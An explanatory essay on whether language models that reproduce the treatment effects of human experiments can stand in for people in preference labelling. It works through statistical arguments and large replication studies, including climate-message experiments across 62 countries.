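# What Replicated Experimental Effects Imply for Using Language Models as Stand-ins for Human Preference Judgments

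## What an experimental effect measures and what a preference label claims

A large language model is a program that continues text, one word or piece of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Since about 2022, researchers have used such models as substitutes for people in surveys and experiments. They describe a person to the model, show it the question or scenario that human subjects saw, and record the reply as if that person had given it. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *Position* and named two possible uses for it: understanding human behaviour and supplying data for training new AI systems.

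Developers train AI models partly on judgments about which of two AI answers people prefer. They need a great many of these judgments, and people supply them slowly and for pay. A developer might reason that because models reproduce the known results of psychology and economics experiments, they respond as people do and can therefore judge for people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss the general pattern as "validate-then-simulate", in which a researcher shows that a model matches human results in one setting, then uses it without humans in a related one. In one of their examples, researchers found that models reproduced the direction of effects in trust games (one player hands over money and hopes for a return) and concluded that models could be used to study human trust more broadly.

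An experimental effect is a difference between two averages, while a preference judgment concerns which option somebody prefers. A model can reproduce the difference and still get the preference wrong.

### Simulated participants

A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer a study as a human participant would. A persona is the description of a person that the model receives before it answers. Two papers formally published in 2023 established the method.

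In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used answers from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They turned each respondent's answers into a short first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other details. OpenAI's GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". For 2012, the Republican vote share was 39.1% in GPT-3's results and 40.4% in the survey. The corresponding shares were 43.2% and 47.7% for 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% for 2020. These results are about levels, where a level is the average answer, or the share choosing an option, within one condition.

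The simulated vote matched the reported one for 85 to 89% of respondents. Much of that agreement probably comes from the backstory, which states the respondent's party. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans, but among pure independents in 2020 it was 53%, with a correlation of 0.02. Argyle and colleagues wrote that their results do not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) simulated experiments rather than surveys. Each persona was only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Huang". In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The largest model they tested on this game accepted fair offers and rejected very low ones at close to human rates, while small models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer.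 They also re-ran Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders the subject to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 subjects. With samples this small, the ten-point gap could be chance. Because the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of the famous studies, Aher and colleagues also wrote new material, including 24 trick sentences for a grammar task and another obedience scenario.

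Aher and colleagues' last experiment failed to reproduce human responses with some of the newer models. People asked for obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, give scattered guesses, but most of the participants simulated by these models gave the exact figure. Aher and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training that makes models more truthful.

These models are now several generations old, but later results have also been uneven. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) collects both strong and weak results. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, one method reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90% of the reliability that a repeat survey of people would show. In the European Social Survey, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 when the prompt didn't name the country and 0.52 when it did. It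 is also unclear whether the personas account for the successful results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) used one half of a human sample to predict correlations in the other half and compared simulated samples against that standard. The set-ups that beat it most often gave the model little or no demographic information.

### Preference labels, reward models and AI feedback

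A preference label records that one option, usually one of two model responses to the same request, is preferred to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The human preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The label consists of the request, the two responses and that choice, with no average and no comparison between experimental conditions.

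Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores responses. They typically take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones, using a formula that depends only on the difference between the two scores. They then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. If the labels share an error, the reward model learns the error as though it were a preference, and the next stage of training pushes the assistant towards it.

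AI feedback means preference labels produced by a language model instead of a person. Some of these labels don't require the model to simulate a participant. For example, a well-informed model can mark a wrong answer about who holds the South African presidency, because that is a matter of fact. But a label for whether people like the added advice to check a recent source is a claim about people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) makes the same distinction for research and says that claims about people require evidence, not just an assumption, that the model corresponds to them.

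### Why a replicated effect can hide a wrong answer

Take an experiment with two conditions. Write Y(1) for the answer a person would give under the treatment, say a reworded message, and Y(0) for the answer the same person would give in the control condition. The treatment effect, as this term is used throughout, is the average one:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E stands for the average over the population, and the sign of the result is the effect direction. Random assignment makes the quantity measurable because two randomly formed groups are alike on average, and each group supplies one of the two terms.

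Now let a model answer instead, and suppose that its average answer is off by b₀ in the control condition and by b₁ under treatment. The simulated effect is then

(E[Y(1)] + b₁) − (E[Y(0)] + b₀) = human effect + (b₁ − b₀)

If the model errs by the same amount in both conditions, the error cancels and the simulated effect is exactly right, whatever the error's size. Hullman and colleagues present a fuller version, due to Perkowski (2025), in which the model also makes a separate error for each individual. Those errors cancel too if they stay the same across conditions. A replicated effect is therefore poor evidence that the model gets the level of responses right in either condition, because subtracting one condition from the other removes errors that would remain in a preference label.

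An invented example shows what is left over when the cancellation is only partial. Participants choose between A and B.

| | Control | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing A | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Simulated participants choosing A | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Model's error | +30 points | +35 points | +5 points |

The simulated effect has the right direction but is 50% larger than the human effect. A researcher who only wants to know whether the treatment raises the share choosing A gets the correct answer. But most people choose B in both conditions, while most simulated participants choose A, so a developer who used the simulated majority as the label would be wrong in both conditions. Single simulated answers would also make poor labels. Under treatment, a random simulated answer matches a random person's choice 45% of the time (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60), less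 often than a coin flip would.

Errors are also unlikely to be equal in both conditions, and *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) identifies one reason. Its 2025 revision compares 991 US respondents with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the regular one. Among people, willingness to buy fell as the price rose. In the simulation it first rose and then fell, so even the direction of the effect was wrong over the lower prices. The prompt had stated the product's price but left other details of the shopping situation unspecified. When Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in those details, a higher price for the product led to a higher price for its competitor and a higher remembered price from the last purchase. A human experiment holds such details fixed, but in the simulation they changed with the treatment.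 Telling the model about the experimental design improved the results for every model they tested, which suggests that part of the problem is how researchers write the prompt.

Simulated effects can be too large or too small. They were too large on average in the biggest replication studies, but in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found that raw model output recovered only 39% of the human effect in experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive. A correction fitted to human answers closed the gap. They show mathematically that such a correction can work even when model and human answers differ in level or scale. However, the model's answer must carry all the information about how the treatment affects people, and the relation between model and human answers must hold in the new setting. Nobody can fully check these conditions for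 a new treatment without human answers, so Persson and colleagues call a test on simulated participants "correct only by assumption".

Mostly accurate labels can also produce wrong estimates of an effect. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which model-made labels were 90% accurate, yet a regression that used them was so biased that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The 10% of labels that were wrong were enough to cause this, because errors correlated with the variable under study do not average out. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) similarly found that the resemblance of simulated survey answers to human answers was a weak guide to whether the effects were right.

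### What even a human experiment leaves open

Suppose the developer runs the experiment on arbitrarily many people instead of the model. The share choosing A is 30% in the control condition and 40% under treatment. This still does not show who prefers what, because each person was observed in only one condition. At least two quite different populations would produce the same figures.

| | Few people change | Many people change |
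|---|---|---|
| Choose A in both conditions | 30% | 0% |
| Switch from B to A | 10% | 40% |
| Switch from A to B | 0% | 30% |
| Choose B in both conditions | 60% | 30% |

Both populations have a treatment effect of +10 points. In the left-hand population, the treatment moves one person in ten, always towards A. In the right-hand one, it moves seven in ten, and nearly half of those move away from A.

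Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out what an experiment can establish here. With no other information about the participants, the share who switch away from A is at most the smaller of the share choosing A in the control condition (30%) and the share choosing B under treatment (60%). When the average effect is positive, the share who switch away can also be zero. The range is therefore 0 to 30%, and the table shows its two ends. Knowing more about the participants can narrow this range, but adding more participants does not. If the population consisted of two equal groups, one going from 0% to 20% and the other staying at 60%, the upper limit would fall to 20%, because nobody in the group that starts at zero can switch away. The range shrinks to a single number only in special cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded characteristics answers alike in one of the conditions.

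A simulated subject can answer under both conditions, so a researcher can compute an individual treatment effect for each one, which *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) counts as one of the method's biggest advantages. But this is the effect of a prompt change on a model given a list of demographic characteristics, and an ordinary experiment provides no matching human quantity to check it against. A model could replicate the 10-point effect perfectly even if its simulated individuals responded as in the left-hand column of the table and the real ones responded as in the right.

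### Five claims, and which uses need them

A simulation can support at least five separate claims about people. In terms of the example, they are:

1. Effect direction: the treatment raises the share choosing A.
2. Effect size: it raises that share by 10 points.
3. Level and spread of answers: 30% choose A and 70% choose B or, where the answers are ratings, the ratings have a certain average and scatter around it to a certain degree.
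4. A particular person's choice: this respondent chooses B.
5. Choices in unfamiliar situations: how people would answer when the options or circumstances differ from anything on which researchers have compared the model with people.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A model that ignored the treatment could get the control level exactly right and still get the effect wrong. A model can also match the average without matching the spread, as the uniformly correct guesses about aluminium show. Even a model that has the right information may not produce it in the form a developer needs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives a case in which a model correctly described a 70–30 split of human answers when asked for it directly, but its own answers, collected one at a time, did not add up to that split.

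The least demanding use is the pilot study, where a researcher wants to know which of several treatments to test on people. The direction of the effects, or a rough ranking of them, is enough, and a mistake leads to only one disappointing experiment. Anthis and colleagues consider simulations ready for this use.

Average labels are meant to record what most people in some population would prefer. To do this, simulated labels must match the share of people who prefer one response over another, or at least fall on the right side of 50%. They must also do so for responses nobody has compared before, since a developer who already had human judgments on a pair would have no use for simulated ones.

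One defensible way to reduce this demand is to treat the two responses as experimental conditions, have simulated participants rate each one separately, and prefer the response with the higher average. The label is then the direction of an effect, so a model that rates everything a point too high still gives the same label. But the cancellation argument requires the model to err equally on both responses, and a model that overrates long answers would not do so when one response is longer. The average can also disagree with the majority. If 60% of people rate response A one point above B, and 40% rate B three points above A, then B has the higher average but more people prefer A. Researchers using this method have to decide whether the label means the higher average or the majority preference.

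Personalised labels, which train or steer a system to suit one user, need that person's choice. Neither a treatment effect nor a correct level can supply it. In the example, a model that estimated the control level exactly and answered B for everybody would be right about 70% of people but wrong about everyone who wanted A.

Predicting what affected people would choose, such as patients facing a new hospital rule, requires knowing the level and spread of preferences within that group, including its minorities. Predicting how far the rule would change their behavior also requires the effect size. If the prediction stands in for a named person's consent or vote, it must match that person's choice. The situation is nearly always unfamiliar, because the rule does not exist yet. Most existing tests do not cover such cases, since according to Anthis and colleagues, researchers have mainly evaluated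 simulations on the best-established survey instruments and the most-studied populations.

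## Two large replications of human experiments with simulated participants

Results from a handful of famous studies could reflect a lucky choice of studies, so two teams re-ran whole collections of experiments. One team found that GPT-4's treatment effects lined up closely with the human ones. The other found that language models regularly produced effects where the human study had found none, though both findings could be true of the same model.

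### GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer assembled 70 survey experiments for a study published in *Nature* in July 2026. Each experiment used a nationally representative US sample, and together they included 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. All 70 were preregistered, meaning that the original researchers recorded their plans before running them. This matters because researchers who choose what to report after seeing the data tend to report flukes, which no forecaster can predict.

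According to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a German newspaper report on the study, the researchers gave GPT-4 the study's set-up, the answer scales and a persona with an age, education, ethnicity, gender, party identification and worldview. They then computed treatment effects from its answers and compared them with the real ones.

The two sets of effects were strongly correlated. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 preprint of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.) The published version used a slightly different archive and also found a strong correlation. Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, did well too. That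 helps with a problem that Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, raised in a commentary on the study. A company can change or retire a model such as GPT-4 without notice, and then nobody can repeat the work.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human forecasters. This is a fairly demanding comparison, since averaging many guesses partly cancels individual errors. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar result for one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5. In the *Nature* study, according to Bickley, the model's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate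 than either alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes.

GPT-4's accuracy, like a human forecaster's, could come from extensive knowledge of what tends to work in experiments. A political scientist may correctly predict that a message will move Republicans by four points without thinking or choosing as a Republican does. GPT-4 was prompted to answer as an imagined person, but the accuracy of the resulting average doesn't show whether it imagined people well.

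### Memorised results

GPT-4's training data might also have included the papers. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or publicly posted by the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. In the preprint, the correlation for these studies was 0.90, slightly above the overall figure, but the difference may mean little because the two sets contain different experiments.

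The result of the cutoff test is good evidence against simple recall, but it doesn't show that the model can handle an unfamiliar situation. The test only excludes an experiment's own results from the training data. A new experiment on a persuasive political message resembles many old ones, and a model that had learned from the old ones could predict the new results well.

Future tests of this kind may be harder to run. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich quoted in the taz report, fears a degenerative process in which findings from synthetic data feed into the next round of synthetic data. If simulated findings enter the literature unlabelled, researchers will be testing new models partly against the output of old ones.

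### How effects can correlate strongly and still be twice too large

GPT-4 overestimated effect sizes by a factor of about two, as both Bickley and taz report. Human forecasters also tended to overestimate them. An invented example with four treatments shows why the correlation did not reveal the overestimation.

| Treatment | Human effect (points) | Simulation that doubles every effect | Simulation that doubles every effect and adds 3 |
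|---|---|---|---|
| W | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| X | +1 | +2 | +5 |
| Y | +2 | +4 | +7 |
| Z | +4 | +8 | +11 |

Both simulations correlate perfectly with the human effects. For simulated effects S, human effects H, any positive number a and any number c:

corr(aS + c, H) = corr(S, H)

Multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the correlation. The predictions in the last column have a correlation of 1 even though they get the direction of treatment W's effect wrong.

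If the inflation is regular, a researcher can remove it. The usual method is to fit a straight line that predicts human effects from simulated ones in studies with known human results, then apply that line to new simulations. Its slope is r × (SD of human effects ÷ SD of simulated effects), where r is the correlation and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. With r = 0.85 and simulated effects spread twice as widely as human ones, the slope is about 0.43. If the line passes through zero, a simulated effect of 10 points becomes a forecast of 4.3. The slope is below one half because the line also allows for the model's irregular errors.

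Slope correction fixes the typical size of the predicted effects but not their ranking or direction, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number changes neither their order nor their signs. Adding a constant can correct some wrong signs, but only if the model errs by a similar amount everywhere.

A straight-line correction also doesn't remove the scatter around the line. At r = 0.85, the typical error after the best correction is still about 53% of the standard deviation of the human effects, calculated as √(1 − r²). At r = 0.5, it is about 87%, hardly better than predicting the average effect every time. Some of this scatter comes from sampling error in the human experiments, not from the model, but the corrected forecast for a single treatment is still rough.

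A slope fitted to one type of study may also be wrong for another. This is a concern because the correlations were lower in Ashokkumar and colleagues' second archive, which contains 606 effects from 15 megastudies, very large experiments that test many treatments side by side. The correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

One likely reason is that the treatments in a megastudy tend to pursue the same goal, so their effects are more similar. Across 70 unrelated experiments, a model can predict well by identifying which topics and outcomes are easy to shift. Within a megastudy, it has to identify which of forty-odd attempts to shift the same outcome works best, which is usually what someone choosing between interventions wants to know. The taz report also describes these studies as field experiments, where the outcome may be people's behavior rather than their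 answers.

Differences between groups are harder still to predict. Bickley notes that the model performed broadly well across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. But good accuracy within each group would not show that the model can predict how the groups differ. Suppose some messages move opinion by 1 point and others by 15, and Democrats and Republicans always differ by 2 points in how far they move. If a model made the same predictions for both groups, those predictions could correlate very well with the results in each group and still miss the difference between them entirely. Someone tailoring a message or an AI system to one of the groups needs to know that difference.

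Researchers can also try to improve the model instead of correcting its output. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on data from 210 past experiments and got better predictions in studies the models had not seen. This approach also needs human data, and it depends on new studies being similar enough to the old ones.

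### Effects where people showed none

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, first released in 2024 and later extended, Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou used language models to replicate published experiments from psychology and management, and checked whether each effect was statistically significant again. By convention, an effect is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The models played students or other adults and gave ratings on scales, according to *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025).

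Later versions cover 156 randomly selected studies and several models. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. The correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was roughly 0.5, and the simulated effects were again too large.

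Simulated participants reproduced interactions less well than main effects. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, such as when a message works only on older people. *The AI interviewer*, a later article on language models as interviewers, cites an earlier version of Cui and colleagues' paper, in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects in 154 experiments but only 47% of interactions.

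A replication rate of 81% sounds impressive until one asks what a significant simulated result should do to somebody's beliefs. By Bayes' rule:

odds of a human effect afterwards = odds before × P(significant simulation | human effect) ÷ P(significant simulation | no human effect)

Even odds are a reasonable starting point, since *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports roughly that success rate for a large replication project across several disciplines. The two rates from Cui and colleagues are the highest across models and may not belong to the same one, so the calculation assumes a model that has both. The fraction is then 0.81 ÷ 0.83, or 0.98, so the simulated result barely changes belief in the human effect, which goes from 50% to 49%.

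| Assumed rates of significant results, with and without a human effect | Ratio | Belief after a significant result, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human experiment: 80% and 5% | 16 | 94% |
| Simulation: 81% and 83% | 0.98 | 49% |
| Simulation with fewer false positives: 81% and 60% | 1.35 | 57% |
| Simulation: 81% and 83%, false positives split evenly between the two directions | 1.95 | 66% |

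The 81% counts only effects in the right direction, while the 83% may include significant results in either direction. A researcher who expects a positive effect would be misled only by the positive ones, so the last row assumes an even split between directions, which favours the simulations. That assumption seems optimistic, because a scenario written to test whether flattery raises generosity tends to suggest its own hypothesis, and a model trained on a lot of psychology would probably produce results that support it.

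Errors in the human studies make the comparison less clear, but they can't account for rates of 81% and 83% in one model. Some of the significant human effects were surely flukes, and some of the non-significant ones were real effects that a small sample missed. But as long as real effects are more common among the significant findings, a model that responded mainly to real effects would score visibly higher on those findings than on the others.

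The false positives are weak evidence against the explanation that the models succeeded by reproducing memorized papers. If they had, they should have reproduced the null results too, although they may have memorized headline findings better than the nulls reported further down.

### Where the significance comes from

A significance test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, the amount by which chance would typically move that difference. With n participants in each condition and answers that have standard deviation s:

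z = difference ÷ (s × √(2/n))

A result counts as significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A simulation can easily get there without a larger difference. Take a trivial effect of 0.1 on a seven-point scale:

| | Standard deviation | Participants per condition | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Simulation with more participants | 1.5 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| Simulation with more uniform answers | 0.3 | 100 | 2.4 |
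| Simulation with both | 0.3 | 2,000 | 10.5 |

These numbers are invented, but both mechanisms are realistic. Adding simulated participants costs almost nothing, and models often give more uniform answers than people do. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found this uniformity in GPT-3.5 when they ran it on studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project in psychology. In the formula, cutting the standard deviation to a fifth has the same effect as recruiting 25 times as many participants.

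Adding simulated participants brings their average closer to the model's own average for the prompt, which may be far from the human average. Since almost any change of wording shifts a model's output a little, nearly every effect will be statistically significant in a large enough simulation. Low variance can also inflate the reported effect sizes, because psychologists often divide an effect by the standard deviation to make studies comparable. If a model reproduced the human difference with half the human standard deviation, the standardized effect would be twice as large as the human one.

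This helps explain how GPT-4 could do so well in the *Nature* study. Suppose three treatments have human effects of 0, 2 and 4 points, and a simulation gives 1, 5 and 9. With enough simulated participants, all three effects would be significant, including the one that doesn't exist in humans, but the ranking would still be perfect. Any useful information in the simulation is in the relative sizes of the effects, and a researcher who only tests whether each one is significant discards it.

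### Field experiments from economics

Chen and colleagues tested models on a wider range of human behaviour, without simulating participants. From 6,544 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024, they selected 276 field experiments, which test a treatment under natural conditions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's set-up and conclusions. For every conclusion, it also wrote a reversed version and one that denied any relationship. If the paper had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that they increase it and that the two are unrelated. An OpenAI model then read the set-up and picked one of the three versions, repeating this 20 times.

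Manual checks removed 377 conclusions that made no sense or did not appear in the paper, leaving 1,261. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when prompted to reason first and 75% of the time when not. Random guessing would give 33%, but a better baseline is probably near 50%, because someone who assumes that economists seldom publish a finding of no relationship has only two options left. Chen and colleagues also left effect sizes out of the task, rewriting "increases income by 30%" as "increases income".

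The 78% is an average, and the framework's accuracy varied widely between conclusions. It was right nearly every time on 71% of them and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Asking again or taking a majority vote over many runs would therefore help very little, and for the 18%, agreement between runs would make a wrong answer look more certain.

It would be useful to know beforehand which conclusions fall into that group. Chen and colleagues point to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their regression only weakly supports this. Topic alone had no significant effect on accuracy, though some combinations of topic and tone did. When GPT-4o was given the plain prompt, a positive tone went with higher accuracy on conclusions about ethnicity and lower accuracy on those about ethical dilemmas. Neither result was significant when the model reasoned first, and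 topic and tone together explained at most 8% of the variation in any set-up. A tendency to predict positive findings about ethnic groups would be a serious fault in a stand-in for human judgment, but these data can't firmly establish it.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o had memorised results. Its training data end in October 2023, and its accuracy was higher on papers from 2024 than on those from any other year. This check is less convincing than the one in the *Nature* study, which also excluded work that had been publicly posted. Economists commonly circulate working papers for years before publication, so GPT-4o could have been trained on drafts of some of the 2024 papers.

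### Choosing what to test, and what a label would need

The evidence is good enough for choosing which treatments to try on people. If human and simulated effects roughly follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the simulation will put two randomly chosen treatments in the right order with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. That is 82% at the preprint's correlation of 0.85 and 67% at the 0.5 from Cui and colleagues. Under the same assumption, the treatment that the simulation ranks first out of ten would have a human effect averaging 1.3 standard deviations above the mean at the higher correlation and 0.8 at the lower. A random pick would average no better than the mean, so even the weaker correlation is useful when simulations are inexpensive. If the ten candidates are versions of the same message, the lower correlations in the megastudies are probably the better guide to how well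 simulation will rank them.

Hullman and colleagues call this order of work "simulate-then-validate", in which the simulation narrows down the designs and people then provide the result. Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archives to assess simulation for pilot testing, selecting interventions and finding published effects that need replicating. They also tried a harmful application. GPT-4 may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages, but Bickley points out that it could still help somebody pick the most damaging ones from an existing set.

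However, a researcher who uses a simulation to plan a pilot should not base the sample size on the simulated effect. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If the real effect is half the simulated one, the study needs four times as many people as the simulated effect would require.

None of these projects compared a model's choice with an individual person's. The *Nature* study simulated invented participants, so there were no real people's answers to match with theirs. Cui and colleagues compared the results of whole experiments, and Chen and colleagues' model never answered as a participant. Survey experiments also differ from preference labelling because people typically read a message and then answer a question about something else, such as a policy, rather than say which message they prefer. A model could therefore predict perfectly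 how far each of two messages moves opinion on a tax and still be wrong about which one readers preferred.

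## Climate messages in 62 countries: realistic answers and wrong effects

A researcher with a new message has no human effect to compare with the simulated one. They often do have human answers to the same questions, so they check whether the simulated answers resemble them, a property known as statistical realism. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Zonghan Li and Feng Ji tested whether this resemblance indicates that the simulated effects are right.

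Their human data come from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in 63 countries. Treatment groups each did one of 11 short exercises, such as reading that 99% of climate scientists agree on global warming or writing a letter for a child to open in 25 years. A control group read a literary passage. Everyone then rated statements about climate change and climate policies, and could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task. Each completed page paid for one real tree.

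The exercises had little effect, raising belief by at most 2.3 points out of 100 and policy support by at most 2.6. None increased tree planting, and four seemed to reduce it, including the one that raised belief most and the one that raised policy support most.

### Two errors from the same answers

Li and Ji had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answer for each of 59,508 participants in 62 countries (they merged Taiwan with China). The persona covered demographics, possessions, social standing, political views and the share of climate scientists that the person thought agreed on human-caused climate change. For people in a treatment group, the prompt also contained the text of their exercise. With tree planting rescaled to 0–100, Li and Ji computed two errors:

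answer error = average of |simulated answer − real answer| over people

effect error = |simulated treatment effect − human treatment effect|

They calculated the effect error separately for each exercise in each country, then averaged.

A model's effect error can grow while its answer error stays the same. Suppose, in an invented example, that half the treated people score 20 points above the model's prediction and half score 20 below. The answer error is 20, and the predicted average is exactly right. If the model's prediction for every treated person were 9 points higher, its errors would be 11 and 29, which still average 20. If its predictions for the control group were right on average, the effect error would rise from 0 to 9.

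For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two standard regressions to the human data, using the same personal characteristics. These are the averages over the two regressions and over the three language models, in points:

| Outcome | Answer error, regressions | Answer error, language models | Effect error, regressions | Effect error, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15.3 | 16.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
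| Policy support | 14.0 | 16.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Tree planting | 40.6 | 42.0 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| All three | 23.3 | 25.0 | 4.3 | 9.1 |

Overall, the language models' error was 1.07 times that of the regressions for answers, but 2.10 times for effects. Comparing only the answers would make the two methods look almost equally good.

How much this counts against the language models depends on the data used to fit the regressions, which Li and Ji describe in two ways. According to their methods section, they fitted a separate regression for each condition, so the regressions used data from people who had received the treatment. A researcher with a new message has no such data. According to a note on the detailed results, they fitted the regressions to all conditions together, using demographic data. Such regressions would predict almost no treatment effect, so the language models would have done worse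 than a forecast of almost no effect.

Some of the effect error also comes from chance in the human data. The 59,508 participants were spread over 62 countries and 12 conditions, or about 80 per group. Tree-planting scores vary so widely that, with groups this size, even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the observed one by about five points in a typical country. This noise adds to the measured error of both methods, so the ratio of 2.10 probably understates how much worse the language models were.

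### Choosing countries and prompts by realism

Realistic answers in a country were little help in deciding whether to trust the simulated effects there. Across countries, the rank correlation between the error in answers and the error in effects was 0.10. GPT-4o-mini's ten best countries for answers and its ten best for effects had three in common, compared with an average of 1.6 if both sets were picked at random. Noise in the human effects would weaken the correlation even if the underlying relation were strong, so the low correlation is better evidence that realism fails as a check in practice than that the two kinds of accuracy are unrelated.

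Within countries, the group with more accurate simulated answers could also have less accurate treatment effects. Claude 3 Haiku's answers were 1.2 points more accurate for people of high social standing than for people of low standing, but its treatment effects were 3.9 points less accurate for the high-standing group.

Li and Ji then chose a prompt by how realistic its answers were, as a developer might. They tested five additions to the basic prompt on 5,093 people from the control group, which has no treatment effect to check. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included the answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. In the full data, this prompt again gave the lowest answer error for all three models, but it increased the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. Claude's effect error on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.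 The increase in effect error is odd because the examples for treated participants were answers from real treated people, so the prompt contained evidence about how the treatment worked.

Another prompt took the model through a theory that people's values shape their behavior through their beliefs and sense of obligation. It didn't consistently make the answers more realistic, but it reduced the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. The model first had to describe the person's values from their profile and then apply that description, which may have made its answers depend more on the person and less on the message. That would reduce the error in an experiment where the messages had so little effect.

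Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two more climate experiments. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) tested six ways of preparing people to resist disinformation. Li and Ji used 5,948 of its participants. The other experiment, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries, tested two messages about the scientific consensus.

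| Experiment | Prompt | Answer error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 countries | Basic | 28.1 | 26.5 |
| 12 countries | Similar people's answers | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| 12 countries | Theory of values | 29.7 | 4.3 |
| 27 countries | Basic | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| 27 countries | Similar people's answers | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| 27 countries | Theory of values | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the prompt with the least realistic answers gave the most accurate effects, although the differences are tiny in the 27-country data. Other parts of the original result did not repeat. Showing the model similar people's answers reduced both errors in the 12-country experiment, so choosing a prompt for realism doesn't always make the effects worse. The twofold gap with the regressions did not reappear either. Both errors were larger for the language models than for the regressions in the 12-country data and about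 the same in the 27-country data. Realism is therefore an unreliable guide to effects in all three datasets, but the size of the gap is specific to the first one.

### From what people believe to what they do

Among people in the 62-country data, belief in climate change and tree planting correlated at only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with similar people's answers and 0.75 with the theory of values. Li and Ji asked about the outcomes in separate sessions, so the model was not simply staying consistent with an earlier answer.

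Suppose we guess that somebody whose climate belief is above the median is also above the median in tree planting. If both followed a normal distribution, we would be right 54% of the time at a correlation of 0.11, 63% at 0.39 and 77% at 0.75. Among real people, then, belief about the climate barely predicts whether somebody will sit through a boring task for it.

Li and Ji conclude that the models partly infer behavior from attitudes, but the correlations alone don't prove this. A person's tree planting also depends on things that no persona mentions, such as whether they are in a hurry, and these weaken the correlation between attitudes and behavior in humans. A simulation that leaves them out would show a stronger correlation even if it never inferred behavior from attitudes.

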